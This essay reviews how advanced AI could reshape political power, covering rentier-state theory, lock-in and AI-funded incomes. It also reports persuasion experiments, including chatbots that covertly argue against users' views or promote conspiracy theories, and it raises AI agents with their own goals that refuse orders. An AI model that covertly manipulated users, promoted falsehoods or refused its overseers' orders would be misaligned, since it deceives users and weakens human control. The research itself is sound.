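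A ruler who depended on a few technology companies would be in a position much like that of a king who depended on a few powerful nobles. The king had a small selectorate (S) and a small winning coalition (W), and he had to treat the nobles well because a rival would need the support of many of the same people. The modern ruler might give the companies contracts, permits and protection from competitors in return for their support. That would be patronage, with the companies as the clients. Ordinary people would have no part in the exchange, just as most peasants had no part in the king's dealings with his nobles.

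### If revolt could not succeed

People outside a ruling coalition have sometimes won concessions by threatening to overthrow it. Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson's theory of democracy, set out most fully in *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy* (2006), is based on this threat. In their model, a rich elite decides how much to tax itself and transfer to the poor, and the poor can revolt. The chance that a revolt would succeed varies over time. When it is high, the rich would rather share some of their wealth than risk losing all of it, but the poor know that the payments will stop when the danger has passed.

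Some invented numbers show why the rich might then extend the vote. Suppose a revolt now would be worth 40 units a year to the poor, after allowing for the damage and the risk of failure. The rich can pay 60 in a dangerous year, but only one year in four is dangerous, and they will pay nothing in the other three. Their promise is therefore worth about 15 a year, so the poor revolt while they can. If everyone can vote, the median voter, in the middle of the range of opinion, sets the tax rate every year. If this brings the poor 45 a year, they accept the vote instead of revolting, and the rich keep what is left. The vote is a credible commitment because it is much harder to take back than a payment.

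Now suppose automated police and armies make a revolt so unlikely to succeed that it is worth only 10 a year. Occasional payments worth 15 are then enough to keep the peace, and the rich do not need to share power. So the pressure to extend the vote could disappear well before revolt became impossible. If revolt did become impossible, the rich would not need to pay anything.

Bueno de Mesquita and Smith object that Acemoglu and Robinson treat the poor as a single group, although a ruler can often buy off some of them. In their own model, the chance of revolt depends on what the ruler does. Free speech and freedom of assembly make people more productive but also help them organise against him. In one of their simulations, a ruler faces a serious threat of revolt only when his coalition has between 39 and 662 members. Below that range people want to rebel but can't organise, and above it they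 could organise but are fairly satisfied. A ruler inside the range can escape the threat by cutting freedoms or providing more public goods, and he prefers to cut freedoms if his coalition has fewer than 494 members.

AI could move a ruler towards the bottom of that range by reducing the number of supporters he needs and by helping him find organisers before they have a following. Real governments have responded to unrest in both ways the simulation predicts. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith found that governments with plenty of oil revenue or foreign aid tended to cut public goods and become more authoritarian, while those that relied on taxpayers tended to provide more public goods and democratise.

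These theories mainly concern rulers who have not yet shared power. They apply less to countries where everyone can already vote and someone would first have to take that right away.

### The case that elections would hold

Goldstein and Salib make the fullest argument for continuity in *Liberalism Forever* (2026). They believe that markets and elected government will remain the best institutions even in a distant future with advanced AI and settlements in space, and that many people who predict disaster overlook how these institutions respond to problems. They compare today's pessimists to Karl Marx, who expected the real problems of early industry, including pressure on wages and the concentration of wealth, to end in crisis. But elected governments built welfare states, and the United States broke up Standard Oil.

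Goldstein and Salib use selectorate theory to support their optimism. A leader who needs majority support can win it most cheaply by providing public goods, and they see no reason why AI would change that. If one private company owned all the AI labour in a country, almost no voters would own any of it, so a politician could win by promising to tax, regulate or even expropriate the company and share the proceeds. They also expect very strong demand for redistribution, because most of the electorate, rather than a small minority, would have lost their work.

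This argument assumes a large W. Selectorate theory explains what leaders do when they have to win under a given set of rules, and the basic model assumes that challengers obey those rules too. It doesn't explain why a leader who could safely ignore an election would hold one. If the company's AI could both run a factory and guard a parliament, a vote to expropriate the company might have no effect. Goldstein and Salib reply in general terms that the vote is hard to revoke because that takes either broad consent or a coup. This requirement protected voters well when a coup needed thousands of willing soldiers, but it would protect them much less in the situation Davidson and his co-authors fear.

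Still, their argument isn't circular. In a country with working elections, voters and courts will have real power while the army and the civil service are still mostly human, and they can use it to decide who may command the machines. Goldstein and Salib accept that liberal institutions will need updating, perhaps radically, so the disagreement is partly about timing. If legislatures act early enough, the law could keep W large after rulers have stopped needing so many people. Otherwise, legislatures will have to ask a ruler to share power he could keep for himself.

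Goldstein and Salib also doubt that revolt will become hopeless. They cite the philosopher Nick Bostrom's suggestion that technology may make powerful weapons cheap enough for ordinary people to get. Rulers would then have more to fear from their citizens and more to gain from a credible promise to share wealth. But the poor in Acemoglu and Robinson's model can offer the rich peace in return because they act together and can call off the revolt. Nobody could make that offer on behalf of every citizen who might have a dangerous weapon. A frightened government might find it easier to put all its citizens under AI surveillance than to satisfy them.

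Finally, they argue that AI agents may have goals of their own. A ruler who used them to make human resistance impossible might have to bargain with them instead, and agents with little wealth might want redistribution too. This would be a new kind of politics in terms of who competes, even if the exchange of service for reward was familiar. The bargaining would help people only if the AIs wanted some of the same things or needed human allies. It also requires AI that can refuse orders, and rulers have strong reasons to choose AI that can't. If such agents could vote, their makers could create more votes by copying them.

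### If competition stopped

In the cases so far, someone still competes for power, whether a voter, a company or an AI. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) consider lock-in, in which nobody can displace a set of rulers or values any longer. In Goldstein and Salib's account of the argument, advanced AI could preserve values unchanged and keep acting on them indefinitely. The argument assumes a single "dominant institution" that has plenty of this AI and that nobody can challenge economically or militarily. Most of the world's powers might even agree to set up such an institution, with AI systems to guarantee that each got part of what it wanted.

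Past tyrannies had rivals. In the interview with Qureshi, Hadshar said that other countries conquered Nazi Germany and outcompeted the Soviet Union. A government that ruled the whole world would have no such rivals. Several powers could also end their competition by permanently dividing the world's resources if AI could enforce the deal, though she isn't sure that such enforcement is technically possible.

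Long rule tends to be bad for the people even without lock-in. In *Political Life Cycles*, Melnick, Smith and Bueno de Mesquita found that the longer leaders stay in power, the fewer total benefits they provide and the larger the share of private rewards, such as opportunities for corruption. Those leaders still had supporters to reward, whereas a locked-in ruler without supporters would have no political reason to provide even private rewards.

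*AGI and World Government* describes how a single institution might become dominant without anyone planning it. The first project to build AGI would have to decide whose instructions the AI follows, and the obvious choice would be the project's own governing board. If the AI then improved itself very quickly, the project could get far enough ahead of everyone else to automate almost the whole economy, disarm other powers without bloodshed and stop anyone from catching up. The project could decide for itself whether to hand power back. The note, which was shared as unfinished work, presents this as one of several possibilities.

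Because the outcome is possible, the note's preferred option is a project run by several democratic governments under a temporary agreement, with a fixed share of the votes for each. Some political competition would remain. The member governments would be a very small selectorate, and any majority among them would be a winning coalition, so they could trade favours or form blocs as governments do now. Competition would stop completely only if one person controlled the project, or if the members bound themselves and their AI never to change course.

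Goldstein and Salib reply that no institution in history has had the dominance that lock-in requires. Elections, the separation of powers and individual rights exist partly to prevent it, and Goldstein and Salib can't see why the members of a free society would agree to give those up. History is weaker evidence here than it looks, because every past empire depended on huge numbers of people who could desert or rebel, and advanced AI might remove that dependence. But empires were also limited by other empires. AI would remove that limit only if one project stayed far enough ahead for long enough to disarm the rest, and Forethought says nobody yet knows how fast or how concentrated AI progress would be. If several countries reached advanced AI at about the same time, each government would still have to bargain with the others, however few people it needed at home.

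## Would people living on AI income become clients of whoever pays it?

If advanced AI did most jobs, most people would earn little from their work and would live on money that came from AI, either directly or through taxes. Whoever paid them would have power over them, but they would be clients only if the payer could stop one person's money because of her politics. If a government could only raise or cut everyone's payment at once, people would still depend on it, but it couldn't make a separate deal with any of them.

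### The argument from oil states

The worry comes from research on rentier states, which live mainly on income, such as oil revenue, that they don't have to raise by taxing their citizens. Hossein Mahdavy introduced the idea in a 1970 study of Iran. In the usual definition, from Beblawi (1987), most of the rent comes from abroad, the government receives it, and only a few people help to produce it. Giacomo Luciani called such governments allocation states, because their main economic task is to hand out money, and contrasted them with production states, which live on what their people produce.

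According to MERIP's *Libya's Revolution Revisited* (1986), a state that taxes its own people needs rules, officials and at least a grudging agreement about how much they should pay. An oil state needs only a few professionals to negotiate with the companies that produce and buy the oil, and those companies in effect collect its revenue. Taxpayers can hide their income, work less or demand a parliament, but people who pay no tax have no revenue to withhold from the state. The oil state may still give them jobs and free services, but it sets the terms and can give more to the generals and leading families whose loyalty it needs.

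Advanced AI could put countries without oil in the same position. As wages shrank, governments would have to tax AI profits instead. *Gradual Disempowerment* argues that governments would then gain less from educating people and lose less by taking away their rights. Redistribution would keep people fed, but it would also give the state economic leverage over citizens, who used to have that leverage over the state.

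Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine make a similar argument in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), a series of essays named after the "resource curse" that economists see in many countries rich in oil or minerals. They apply the argument to companies as well as governments. Parents might still want human teachers, for example, but nobody with money would have an economic reason to fund the school. They expect the incentive to be stronger than in oil states, which still need some workers and know the oil will run out.

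Drago and Laine would take it as a sign that the curse had begun if corporate taxes' share of government revenue rose towards the share that oil supplies in oil-rich states. In 2022, corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of government revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies. Oil supplies about 30% of government revenue in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. Norway is an awkward example for them because its government remains one of the world's most accountable.

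### Who would own the AI?

Goldstein and Salib reply that this argument misuses Beblawi, who wrote that domestic rent, however large, is not enough to make a rentier state. A Gulf monarchy owns its oil and sells it to foreigners, whereas a government that taxed privately owned AI would need the owners to keep producing and to pay their taxes. If they refused, the government would lose revenue, just as it does now when workers strike.

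They are right about Beblawi, but the distinction may not protect most people. If a country's AI companies sold to the whole world, much of its tax revenue would ultimately come from foreign customers, as oil money does. Large data centres are also few and hard to hide, so a small tax office might be able to raise revenue that now requires the cooperation of millions of workers. And only the owners could go on this kind of strike, because people who owned no AI would have nothing to shut down.

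Much therefore depends on who the owners are. Goldstein and Salib name four possibilities: the state, a handful of competing companies, the public and the AIs themselves.

A country whose government owned the AI would come closest to the Gulf monarchies, since the government would need neither taxpayers nor private owners. Goldstein and Salib point out that Norway's government controls much of the country's oil wealth and is still responsive, because it depends on voters and on private companies that help extract the oil. Advanced AI could do those companies' work, leaving only elections to keep the government responsive.

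Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, describes how a few powerful companies could bargain with the government over their taxes. In this scenario, income tax revenue falls just as millions of people start to need benefits, so the government makes a deal with the AI companies to tax corporations and capital instead. In return, the companies gain a say in what the government pays for. They can also fund politicians, and they can deny their AI to people they dislike or secretly give those people a worse version, which would be hard to prove.

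Carvalho presents this as an unlikely worst case and thinks the danger would be much smaller if anyone could build and run capable AI cheaply. He expects other countries to have even less bargaining power than the United States, because AI companies could record their profits in tax havens. People in those countries might depend on a foreign company, or on a foreign government whose elections they couldn't vote in.

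Voters might still overrule the companies, as Goldstein and Salib expect. Boix (2021) made a more cautious version of this forecast in *AI and the Economic and Informational Foundations of Democracy*. He argued that elections have a "re-equilibrating" effect that keeps democracy stable, because politicians who fear losing office respond when an economic shock hurts voters. He counted 69 democratic breakdowns between 1800 and 2007, none in a country with an income above $10,000 per person.

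Boix added that the shock must not be too sudden and that the owners of AI must not capture the politicians. He was already worried about capture, because the richest 0.01% of American households gave 10–15% of federal campaign money until the early 1990s but 40% in 2012. He also expected companies that hired few people to resist paying for schools and other public services that did little for them. His historical evidence is reassuring about ordinary recessions and new machines, but every rich democracy he studied still needed most of its people to work.

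Boix suggested widening ownership through a "universal basic capital", perhaps funded by a tax on robots, which would give each child an investment at birth. As adults they could spend the returns but never the investment itself. That restriction matters because people might otherwise sell their investments. In 1992 Russia gave its citizens vouchers for shares in state companies, but many people sold theirs cheaply, and a small group ended up with the most valuable companies.

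But ten million people with small shares in a fund can't easily agree to shut down a data centre, so they would have little of the power to strike that Goldstein and Salib describe. Their shares would still be property, which a government usually finds harder to take away than a benefit.

Billions of AI agents might own themselves and sell their labour to buy electricity and computing power. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of notes posted on an online forum, argues that they probably wouldn't end up with most of the money. Copying AIs is easy, so competition might push their wages down to what it costs to run them. If wages stayed higher than that, people could tax them at more than half and share the proceeds. The notes conclude that the greater danger is a concentration of wealth among a few people. But if governments bargain with those they tax, as rentier theory assumes, then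 a government that got its revenue from AI workers, and none from the people it supported, would have reason to listen to the AIs.

### What oil money did to governments

Michael Ross's *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) provided some of the best-known evidence for the rentier argument. Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that countries more reliant on oil exports were less democratic, even after adjusting for income. But Saudi Arabia differs from Denmark in many ways besides its oil, and statistical adjustments can't account for all of them.

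Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, compared each country with itself over time, using data from 1800 to 2006. If oil harmed democracy, a country should have become less democratic, or democratised more slowly, as it grew more dependent on oil. They found no such tendency and concluded that earlier studies had mistaken other differences between countries for effects of oil.

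Ross and Jørgen Juel Andersen reexamined the same data in *The Big Oil Change* (2014). They accept that Haber and Menaldo may be right about the years before the 1970s, but they find that oil has clearly held back transitions to democracy since about 1980. They argue that this happened because governments in developing countries captured oil profits in the 1970s that had mostly gone to foreign companies.

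If they are right, oil damaged politics once governments got the money. To fund a basic income from AI, a government would have to capture a large share of AI profits, as oil states did with oil profits in the 1970s, and this would make it more like a rentier state. If it left the profits with the owners, it would avoid that danger, but people without work would have nothing to live on.

The evidence is more encouraging for countries that are already democratic. Caselli and Tesei (2011), in *Resource Windfalls, Political Regimes, and Political Stability*, found that sudden gains in resource income had no effect on the political system in democracies, but tended to make dictatorships harsher. Drago and Laine cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most countries became less democratic after they discovered oil, but those that already had fairly strong democracies did not.

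Under a dictatorship, people may get a great deal or almost nothing. Drago and Laine cite a comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Both countries were very poor around 1970, and each then had a single ruler for decades. Between 1995 and 2014, both earned slightly more than $8,000 a year per person from natural resources. Oman built public services, and child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, the president's small circle kept the money, and infant mortality was still 109 per thousand in 2010. Eibl and Hertog argue that oil rulers share their wealth when they fear a revolt. Drago and Laine doubt that rulers with AI surveillance and cheap armed drones would still have that fear.

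Norway was a stable democracy with honest officials long before it found oil, and its oil fund is now worth more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 per person. Each year the government spends a limited amount of this through the ordinary budget, which parliament debates, rather than paying it out to individuals. Norway shows that a good government can stay good after receiving a fortune. But most Norwegian adults work and pay income tax, and staying good would be harder for a government that no longer needed its people's taxes.

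Alaska abolished its personal income tax in 1980, and since 1982 it has paid almost every resident, including children, an equal yearly dividend from a fund built on oil revenue. The state's first plan would have paid people more for each year they had lived there, but the US Supreme Court struck it down for treating newcomers unequally.

Alaskans have defended the dividend. In 1999, the government asked voters whether it could spend some of the fund's earnings on public services, and 83% said no. But in 2016, when oil prices were low, Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the money set aside for that year's dividend, and each person got $1,022. The state's supreme court upheld the veto because the constitution protects the fund but doesn't guarantee the payment. In 2018, Mike Dunleavy won the governorship after promising full dividends, which the legislature then refused to pay.

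Dunleavy's offer wasn't clientelism, because he offered the same money to people who voted against him. Politicians set the size of the dividend, but Alaskans can compare what each candidate promises and vote against those who cut it. They also have other income, so a cut hurts them far less than it would hurt people who lived on the dividend alone.

### What happens when people need fewer favours

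None of this evidence directly shows how an income affects a client's tie to a patron. The best experiment on that question comes from the dry north-east of Brazil, where many poor families ask local politicians for water, medicine and medical care. In *Vulnerability and Clientelism* (2022), Bobonis, Gertler and colleagues tested whether people less exposed to drought would ask for fewer favours.

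The researchers worked with a Brazilian non-profit network that builds concrete cisterns next to houses. Each holds up to 16,000 litres of rainwater from the roof or water delivered by truck. They picked neighbourhoods at random in 40 municipalities and assigned free cisterns to 615 households, while 693 others served as a comparison group. Local politicians had no say in who got one.

In the comparison group, 17.7% of people asked a local politician for a private benefit in a given year. The cisterns reduced this by 3.0 percentage points, or about a sixth, and requests stayed lower in the year after the 2012 local elections. Almost all of the drop came from people who had talked to a local politician at least monthly before the campaign, which the researchers took as a sign of a clientelist relationship. Requests from this group fell by 10.9 points, or 38%.

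The researchers estimated that a cistern also made a person 10.1 percentage points less likely to vote for a mayor seeking re-election. They could estimate this because Brazil publishes results for each voting machine, and they knew which machines the people in their study had used. They interpret clientelism as a kind of insurance, in which people vote for a mayor so that they can ask for help when they need it. A family with its own water needs this insurance less. People vote for the mayor more often than they ask for help, which would explain why votes fell more than requests.

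The effects may be larger than these figures suggest, because many households in the comparison group got cisterns from other programmes during the study. But the researchers built only about 14 cisterns per municipality, too few to make politicians change their methods. If every family had a cistern, politicians might do more to exploit people's need for medicine. A 2023 reanalysis by other researchers reproduced the main results but questioned whether the drop in requests was confined to clients. Bobonis and colleagues replied that it was, even under a stricter definition of a client.

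Cash programmes in Latin America are closer to a basic income. Mexico's Progresa, which began in 1997, paid mothers in poor families if their children went to school and had health checks. It chose the families by formula, so local politicians couldn't add supporters to the list or remove opponents. An earlier programme, Pronasol, had left the president and his party much more freedom to choose who benefited.

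Voters might still reward the government out of gratitude. The government had used a lottery to decide which villages joined Progresa first, so Ana De La O could compare voting in the 2000 presidential election between villages that had been enrolled for 21 months and villages that had been enrolled for six. In 2013 she reported that longer enrolment raised both turnout and the ruling party's share of the vote. Kosuke Imai, Gary King and Carlos Velasco Rivera corrected errors in the data and reported in 2020 that the programme had no effect on support for the ruling party.

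In Uruguay, Marco Manacorda and two colleagues found stronger signs of gratitude. Families just poor enough to qualify for a cash programme were 11 to 13 percentage points more likely than families who just missed out to prefer the current government to the previous one. But people who keep the money however they vote aren't clients, even if they are grateful.

Brazil's Bolsa Família also seems to have weakened local patrons. Town halls register the families, but the federal government decides who qualifies and pays them through bank cards. Anderson Frey (2019) compared similar municipalities where the programme reached different shares of the poor. Where it reached more of them, sitting mayors lost some of their advantage, elections became more competitive, and parties that relied on clientelism did worse. This fits the results of the cistern trial, although here a government provided the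 help.

### What separates an entitlement from a favour

These programmes made people less dependent on their first source of support by giving them a second, but an AI income might be the only support people had. In the simplified model of vote-buying used earlier, suppose a voter lives on a payment worth a hundred times what she gives up by supporting the government, and would lose it forever if she were caught being disloyal. A one-in-nine-hundred chance of detection is then enough to keep her loyal. If the payment were worth only twelve times what she gives up, the chance would have to be one in a hundred. A government that could credibly threaten to end the larger payment would therefore need to monitor voters very little.

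The threat works only if someone can carry it out against her alone. The table compares several benefits in this respect.

| Benefit | Can someone take it from one person? | Can someone take it from everyone? |
|---|---|---|
| Patronage job | Yes, whoever controls the post | Yes |
| Progresa payment | Only under published rules, such as those on school attendance | Yes, and Mexico's government ended the programme in 2019 |
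| Alaska's dividend | Only under published rules, such as those on people in prison for serious crimes | Yes, the legislature or governor can cut it every year |
| Free use of a company's AI | Yes, the company can close an account | Yes |
| Household cistern | Not easily, once it is built | Not easily |

An automatic payment to everyone is safest when the law fixes the amount and the people who administer it can't change it for an individual. If they think someone doesn't qualify, they should have to prove it to an independent court and keep paying her until the court decides, because a right of appeal helps her much less if she has no money for food while she waits.

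The payer should also know as little as possible about the people it pays. A payment office needs to know that a woman is alive and lives in the country, but not which demonstrations she attends. If it shares a database with the police, an official can punish her without admitting it, for example by flagging her account for an endless identity check. Software can make this easy to do quietly, but it can also make the abuse easier to detect if outsiders are free to compare how often the government suspends payments to its critics and to its supporters.

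Cash protects people better than free services from a single company. Someone who gets money can take it to another supplier, but someone whose doctor, adviser and link to the government all run on one company's AI could lose all three if it closes her account. The company might not care about her vote but still want her to stop criticising it or to support it against a new tax, in which case it would be a patron in the full sense.

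An asset that people own, such as a cistern or Boix's basic capital, protects them more than a monthly payment because nobody has to decide to give it to them again. Having several sources of income would also help. Someone with an investment, a national payment and a local one could lose any one of them without starving, so none of the payers could easily control her.

These protections make it harder to single anyone out, but a government can still cut everyone's payment. In a democracy, such a cut gives almost every voter the same grievance, as Alaska's governors have learned. Where people can't vote the government out, equal treatment protects them only from favouritism, and the government could still make them all poor.

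Whoever pays an AI income to "everyone" would still have to decide who counts. In the Gulf states, where foreigners do much of the work, the main economic divide is between citizens, who share in the oil money, and foreign residents, who mostly don't. Since 2024 Kuwait has stripped tens of thousands of people of their citizenship, many of them women who had gained it through marriage. Because Kuwait's generous public benefits depend on citizenship, they lost those too. The larger an AI income was, the more each person would stand to gain or lose from the rules about who qualified.

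## Would group loyalties fade when goods are plentiful and everyone has an AI adviser?

Kuwait shows that wealth alone doesn't stop a state from dividing people into insiders and outsiders. Advanced AI could make many countries richer than Kuwait and give everyone an adviser that answers questions about politics. The added wealth might weaken group loyalties by leaving people less to fight over, and the advisers might do so by correcting false beliefs about the other side.

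### What plenty could settle

The hopeful argument is that people fight hardest over things they can't do without. A family that depends on a single well has good reason to stand by the clan that controls it. If AI made food, housing and medicine cheap, losing an election would hurt people less, and a faction that was already comfortable would gain less from a coup.

Research on civil war gives some support to the idea that group loyalties fade when goods are plentiful. Fearon and Laitin (2003), in *Ethnicity, Insurgency, and Civil War*, found that the civil wars of 1945 to 1999 broke out much more often in poor countries. Once they allowed for income, countries with more ethnic or religious diversity were no more likely to have a civil war. But they think poverty matters mainly because poor states have weak armies and police. Their finding also concerns violence, and loyalties can last without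 it. Belgium is rich and peaceful, yet nearly all its parties draw their voters from only one of its two main language groups.

John Maynard Keynes predicted in *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930) that growth could solve the economic problem within a century, meaning that it could meet the needs people feel regardless of what their neighbours have. But he thought people's desire to be above their neighbours might have no limit.

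Fred Hirsch built a theory on this desire in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976). He called a good positional if its value depends on having more of it than others, such as a senior job or the degree that leads to it. If everyone gets a degree, employers ask for a higher one, and people study for more years without improving their chances of getting the job. Hirsch argued that growth makes this competition worse, because people who have enough of everything else spend more on positional goods.

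Even if AI gave every child an excellent tutor, only one could be top of the class. Much of what people win in politics also can't go to everyone. A country has one president, and a national abortion law can't be strict for one side and permissive for the other. A larger budget makes it easier for politicians to settle spending disputes by splitting the money, but it doesn't help with disputes over things that can't be split.

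Ronald Inglehart's surveys suggest that voters pay more attention to non-economic disputes as they get richer. From 1970 he asked West Europeans to choose their country's most important goals from a short list. He called people materialists if they chose keeping order and fighting rising prices, and post-materialists if they chose free speech and giving people more say in government. In the early 1970s materialists outnumbered post-materialists by about four to one, but the gap was much smaller among young adults, who had grown up in peace and prosperity. By about 2000 the two groups were roughly equal. *Trump, Brexit, and the Rise of Populism* (Inglehart and Norris, 2016) reported that party manifestos in 13 Western democracies had given more space to non-economic issues than to economic ones since the 1980s.

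Politics in these countries did not become less tribal as a result. Inglehart and Norris argue that progress on causes such as minority rights provoked a reaction from people who felt they were losing their country, and that populist parties grew out of it. Inglehart also thought that insecurity makes people unite against outsiders. If he was right, feeling secure matters more than being rich. People living on an AI income that the government could cut every year might be comfortable and still feel insecure.

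### Do groups need anything to fight over?

A famous experiment seemed to show that rivalry comes from competing for prizes. In 1954 Muzafer Sherif and his colleagues took 22 boys of about eleven to a summer camp in Oklahoma, in two groups that at first didn't know about each other. When the groups competed for medals and penknives, they soon burned each other's flags and raided each other's cabins. The boys became friendlier when they had to work together, for example to restore the camp's water supply.

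Henri Tajfel wanted to know how much rivalry would remain between groups without a contest between them. In *Social Categorization and Intergroup Behaviour* (1971), he and three colleagues told schoolboys in Bristol that they were being grouped by which of two abstract painters they preferred, but assigned them to groups at random. No boy knew who else was in his group. Each then divided points, worth small sums of money, between two other boys, knowing only their code numbers and groups.

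Most boys favoured their own group, although none could give points to himself. On one sheet, the choice at one end gave 19 points to a boy in the chooser's own group and 25 to a boy in the other group. The choice at the other end gave them 7 and 1. The first choice gave both recipients the most, but choosers tended to give up some of their own side's points to stay ahead. They were treating the points as a positional good, and a motive like that could survive any amount of wealth.

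Later experiments suggest that the boys may have expected their own group to favour them in return, since each knew that the others were handing out points too. When Toshio Yamagishi and his colleagues told people that their own reward was fixed, the favouritism largely disappeared. Balliet, Wu and De Dreu (2014) pooled 212 estimates in *Ingroup Favoritism in Cooperation* and found that people cooperate somewhat more with their own group, by about a third of a standard deviation, and that the difference was larger when people's rewards depended on one another. This helps the hopeful argument, because people who needed nothing from their group might favour it less.

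But people also favour their party when they can expect nothing in return. In *Fear and Loathing across Party Lines* (2015), Iyengar and Westwood asked Americans to choose which of two school-leavers should get a scholarship. About 80% of partisans chose the applicant from their own party, and most did so even when the other applicant had better grades.

Lilliana Mason's *Uncivil Agreement* (2018) explains why partisan anger has grown in the United States. Americans' party loyalties used to cut across their religion and race more than they do now. As these identities lined up, a defeat for the party felt like a defeat for the other groups a person belonged to, and people became angrier than their policy disagreements would explain. Americans' warmth towards the other party has fallen for three decades, as Lira Luttges, Castelo and colleagues (2026) note in *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces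 Cross-Partisan Animosity*, even though the country became much richer over the same period.

The Praxis project's essay *Singularity Politics* forecasts that AI will give groups something new to demand. It predicts that wages, and the influence that goes with them, will pass to a few AI companies with close ties to the government. Workers would organise along ideological, religious and ethnic lines while they still had work to withhold. They would demand shares of a basic income, policy changes and AI that reflected their values, and some would threaten to emigrate if the government refused. Praxis has a stake in this forecast because it promotes new nations, calls itself "the first Digital Nation", plans to settle territory and is recruiting for a coalition of its own.

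The essay doesn't explain why the coalitions would be religious or ethnic. Chandra's explanation of ethnic blocs in India would apply if officials could choose who got benefits, but not if everyone got an equal basic income. Even then, religious blocs could stay together to demand that AI follow their values, because no formula can settle whose values it should follow.

An AI adviser might also make voters rely less on the ethnic head counts that Chandra describes. It could search public appointment records and tell a voter whether a minister favours people from his region or only people from his old school. But it could just as easily give her a more accurate count of her own group.

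### How far AI can change what people believe

A single conversation with an AI can change people's opinions. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), the largest set of experiments, tested 19 models on 76,977 British adults, across 707 political issues. One version of GPT-4o moved opinion by almost 12 points on a 100-point scale. In an earlier round, between 36% and 42% of the model's effect remained a month later. Tailoring the argument to the person added less than half a point on average. The models persuaded people mainly by giving them many facts, or claims that sounded like facts, and the methods that made the models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

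AI can also correct false beliefs. In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported that talking to a chatbot reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory by about a fifth, and that the effect lasted at least two months. Their 2026 paper, *Just the Facts*, investigated why in two experiments with 2,193 Americans. In one, belief fell by 14.6 points out of 100, compared with 1.4 points among people who chatted about something else. In the other, it made little difference whether the chatbot was told to inform or persuade, or whether people knew it would try to change their minds. But when it had to argue without evidence, belief fell by only 3.8 points, compared with 10.9 otherwise. Even among people whose friends and family mostly shared the theory, belief fell by about 7 points more than in the control group.

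Debunking one conspiracy theory may do little to stop people from believing the next. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) followed people who had discussed their theories about the assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk with an AI that tried to debunk them. A month later, they were no less inclined than others to believe conspiracy theories about a shooting at a Mormon church.

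AI can also strengthen belief in conspiracy theories. For *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) recruited 3,996 Americans to discuss with an AI a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. In the first experiment, an AI that argued against the theory reduced belief by 12.1 points, and one that argued for it increased belief by 13.6. When the researchers told a model to use only accurate arguments, the increase shrank to 4.6 points, while debunking worked about as well as before. A newer model, GPT-5.2, almost always refused to promote the theories. Whether an AI adviser makes people's beliefs more or less accurate therefore depends heavily on how its owner trains and instructs it.

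In these experiments, the researchers paid people to discuss a particular subject. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 American voters a chatbot and mostly let them choose the subject. For some of them, the chatbot covertly argued against their view of universal basic income whenever the conversation allowed it. After eight weeks, these people's opinions had moved by 0.034 standard deviations. A single openly persuasive conversation moved another group's opinions by 0.36, about ten times as much.

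The hidden campaign failed partly because four in ten of its targets never heard the argument. The others heard it rarely, usually in a sentence or two. Targets also seem to have noticed the campaign, since they rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it. Velez and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic for a week in September 2026, when about 0.5% of American conversations with its chatbot, Claude, concerned elections or voting, and about 0.01% included a question about whom to vote for. People can therefore have an AI adviser and rarely ask it about politics, though they may ask more often as they rely on AI for more decisions.

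### Changing a belief without changing sides

People can accept that their side was wrong and still stay on it. During the 2016 presidential campaign, Brendan Nyhan and three colleagues showed Americans corrections of false claims by Donald Trump. Their paper, *Taking Fact-Checks Literally But Not Seriously?* (2019), reports that his supporters' beliefs became more accurate but they liked him as much as before.

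A chatbot that argues for a candidate does a little better. AEI's *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion* describes an experiment from the 2024 campaign in which about six minutes with a chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. The effects were larger in Canada and Poland. This is a large shift compared with the effect of a television advertisement, but it would leave most committed supporters on the same side.

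Feelings about the parties can also change while opinions stay the same. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (Kim, Seckin and colleagues, 2026), 1,983 Americans discussed an issue they cared about with a chatbot that posed as a Democrat or a Republican and either agreed or disagreed with them. Before the conversation, people felt an average of 47.5 points warmer towards their own party than towards the other. Compared with talking to an ally who agreed, talking to an opponent who agreed narrowed this gap by 5.3 points, and talking to an ally who disagreed narrowed it by 3.1, mainly because people cooled towards their own party. Neither conversation changed people's position on the issue, and the effects on warmth had disappeared a month later.

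Lira Luttges and colleagues had people talk to a chatbot that represented a typical member of the other party. In one experiment, Democrats then rated Republicans at 29 on a 100-point scale of warmth, compared with 17 in the control groups. The chatbot seems to have worked by giving people information, since many Democrats had badly underestimated how much Republicans care about the environment. When the researchers repeated the experiment, most of the extra warmth faded within a week.

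The chatbot also made people a little more willing to meet their opponents. In another experiment, participants chose between spending three minutes talking to a real member of the other party and three minutes thinking about their own death. Of those who had talked to the chatbot, 67% chose the conversation, compared with 61% of those who had had an unrelated chat.

In these experiments, corrected beliefs lasted longer than warmer feelings, perhaps because people go back to the same friends, news and party, which remind them whose side they are on. If so, occasional conversations with an AI wouldn't do much to weaken tribal politics, though nobody has tested the effect of years of them.

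AI can also get people to act on loyalties they already have. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments, with 14,779 people in total, in which AI models asked British adults to sign real petitions. The conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. Opinions changed mostly among people who had not supported the cause, but the extra signatures came mostly from people who already did. The conversations that changed the most minds were also not the ones that got the most signatures. If the same is true of voting, AI would help parties more by turning out their own supporters than by winning over other parties' supporters.

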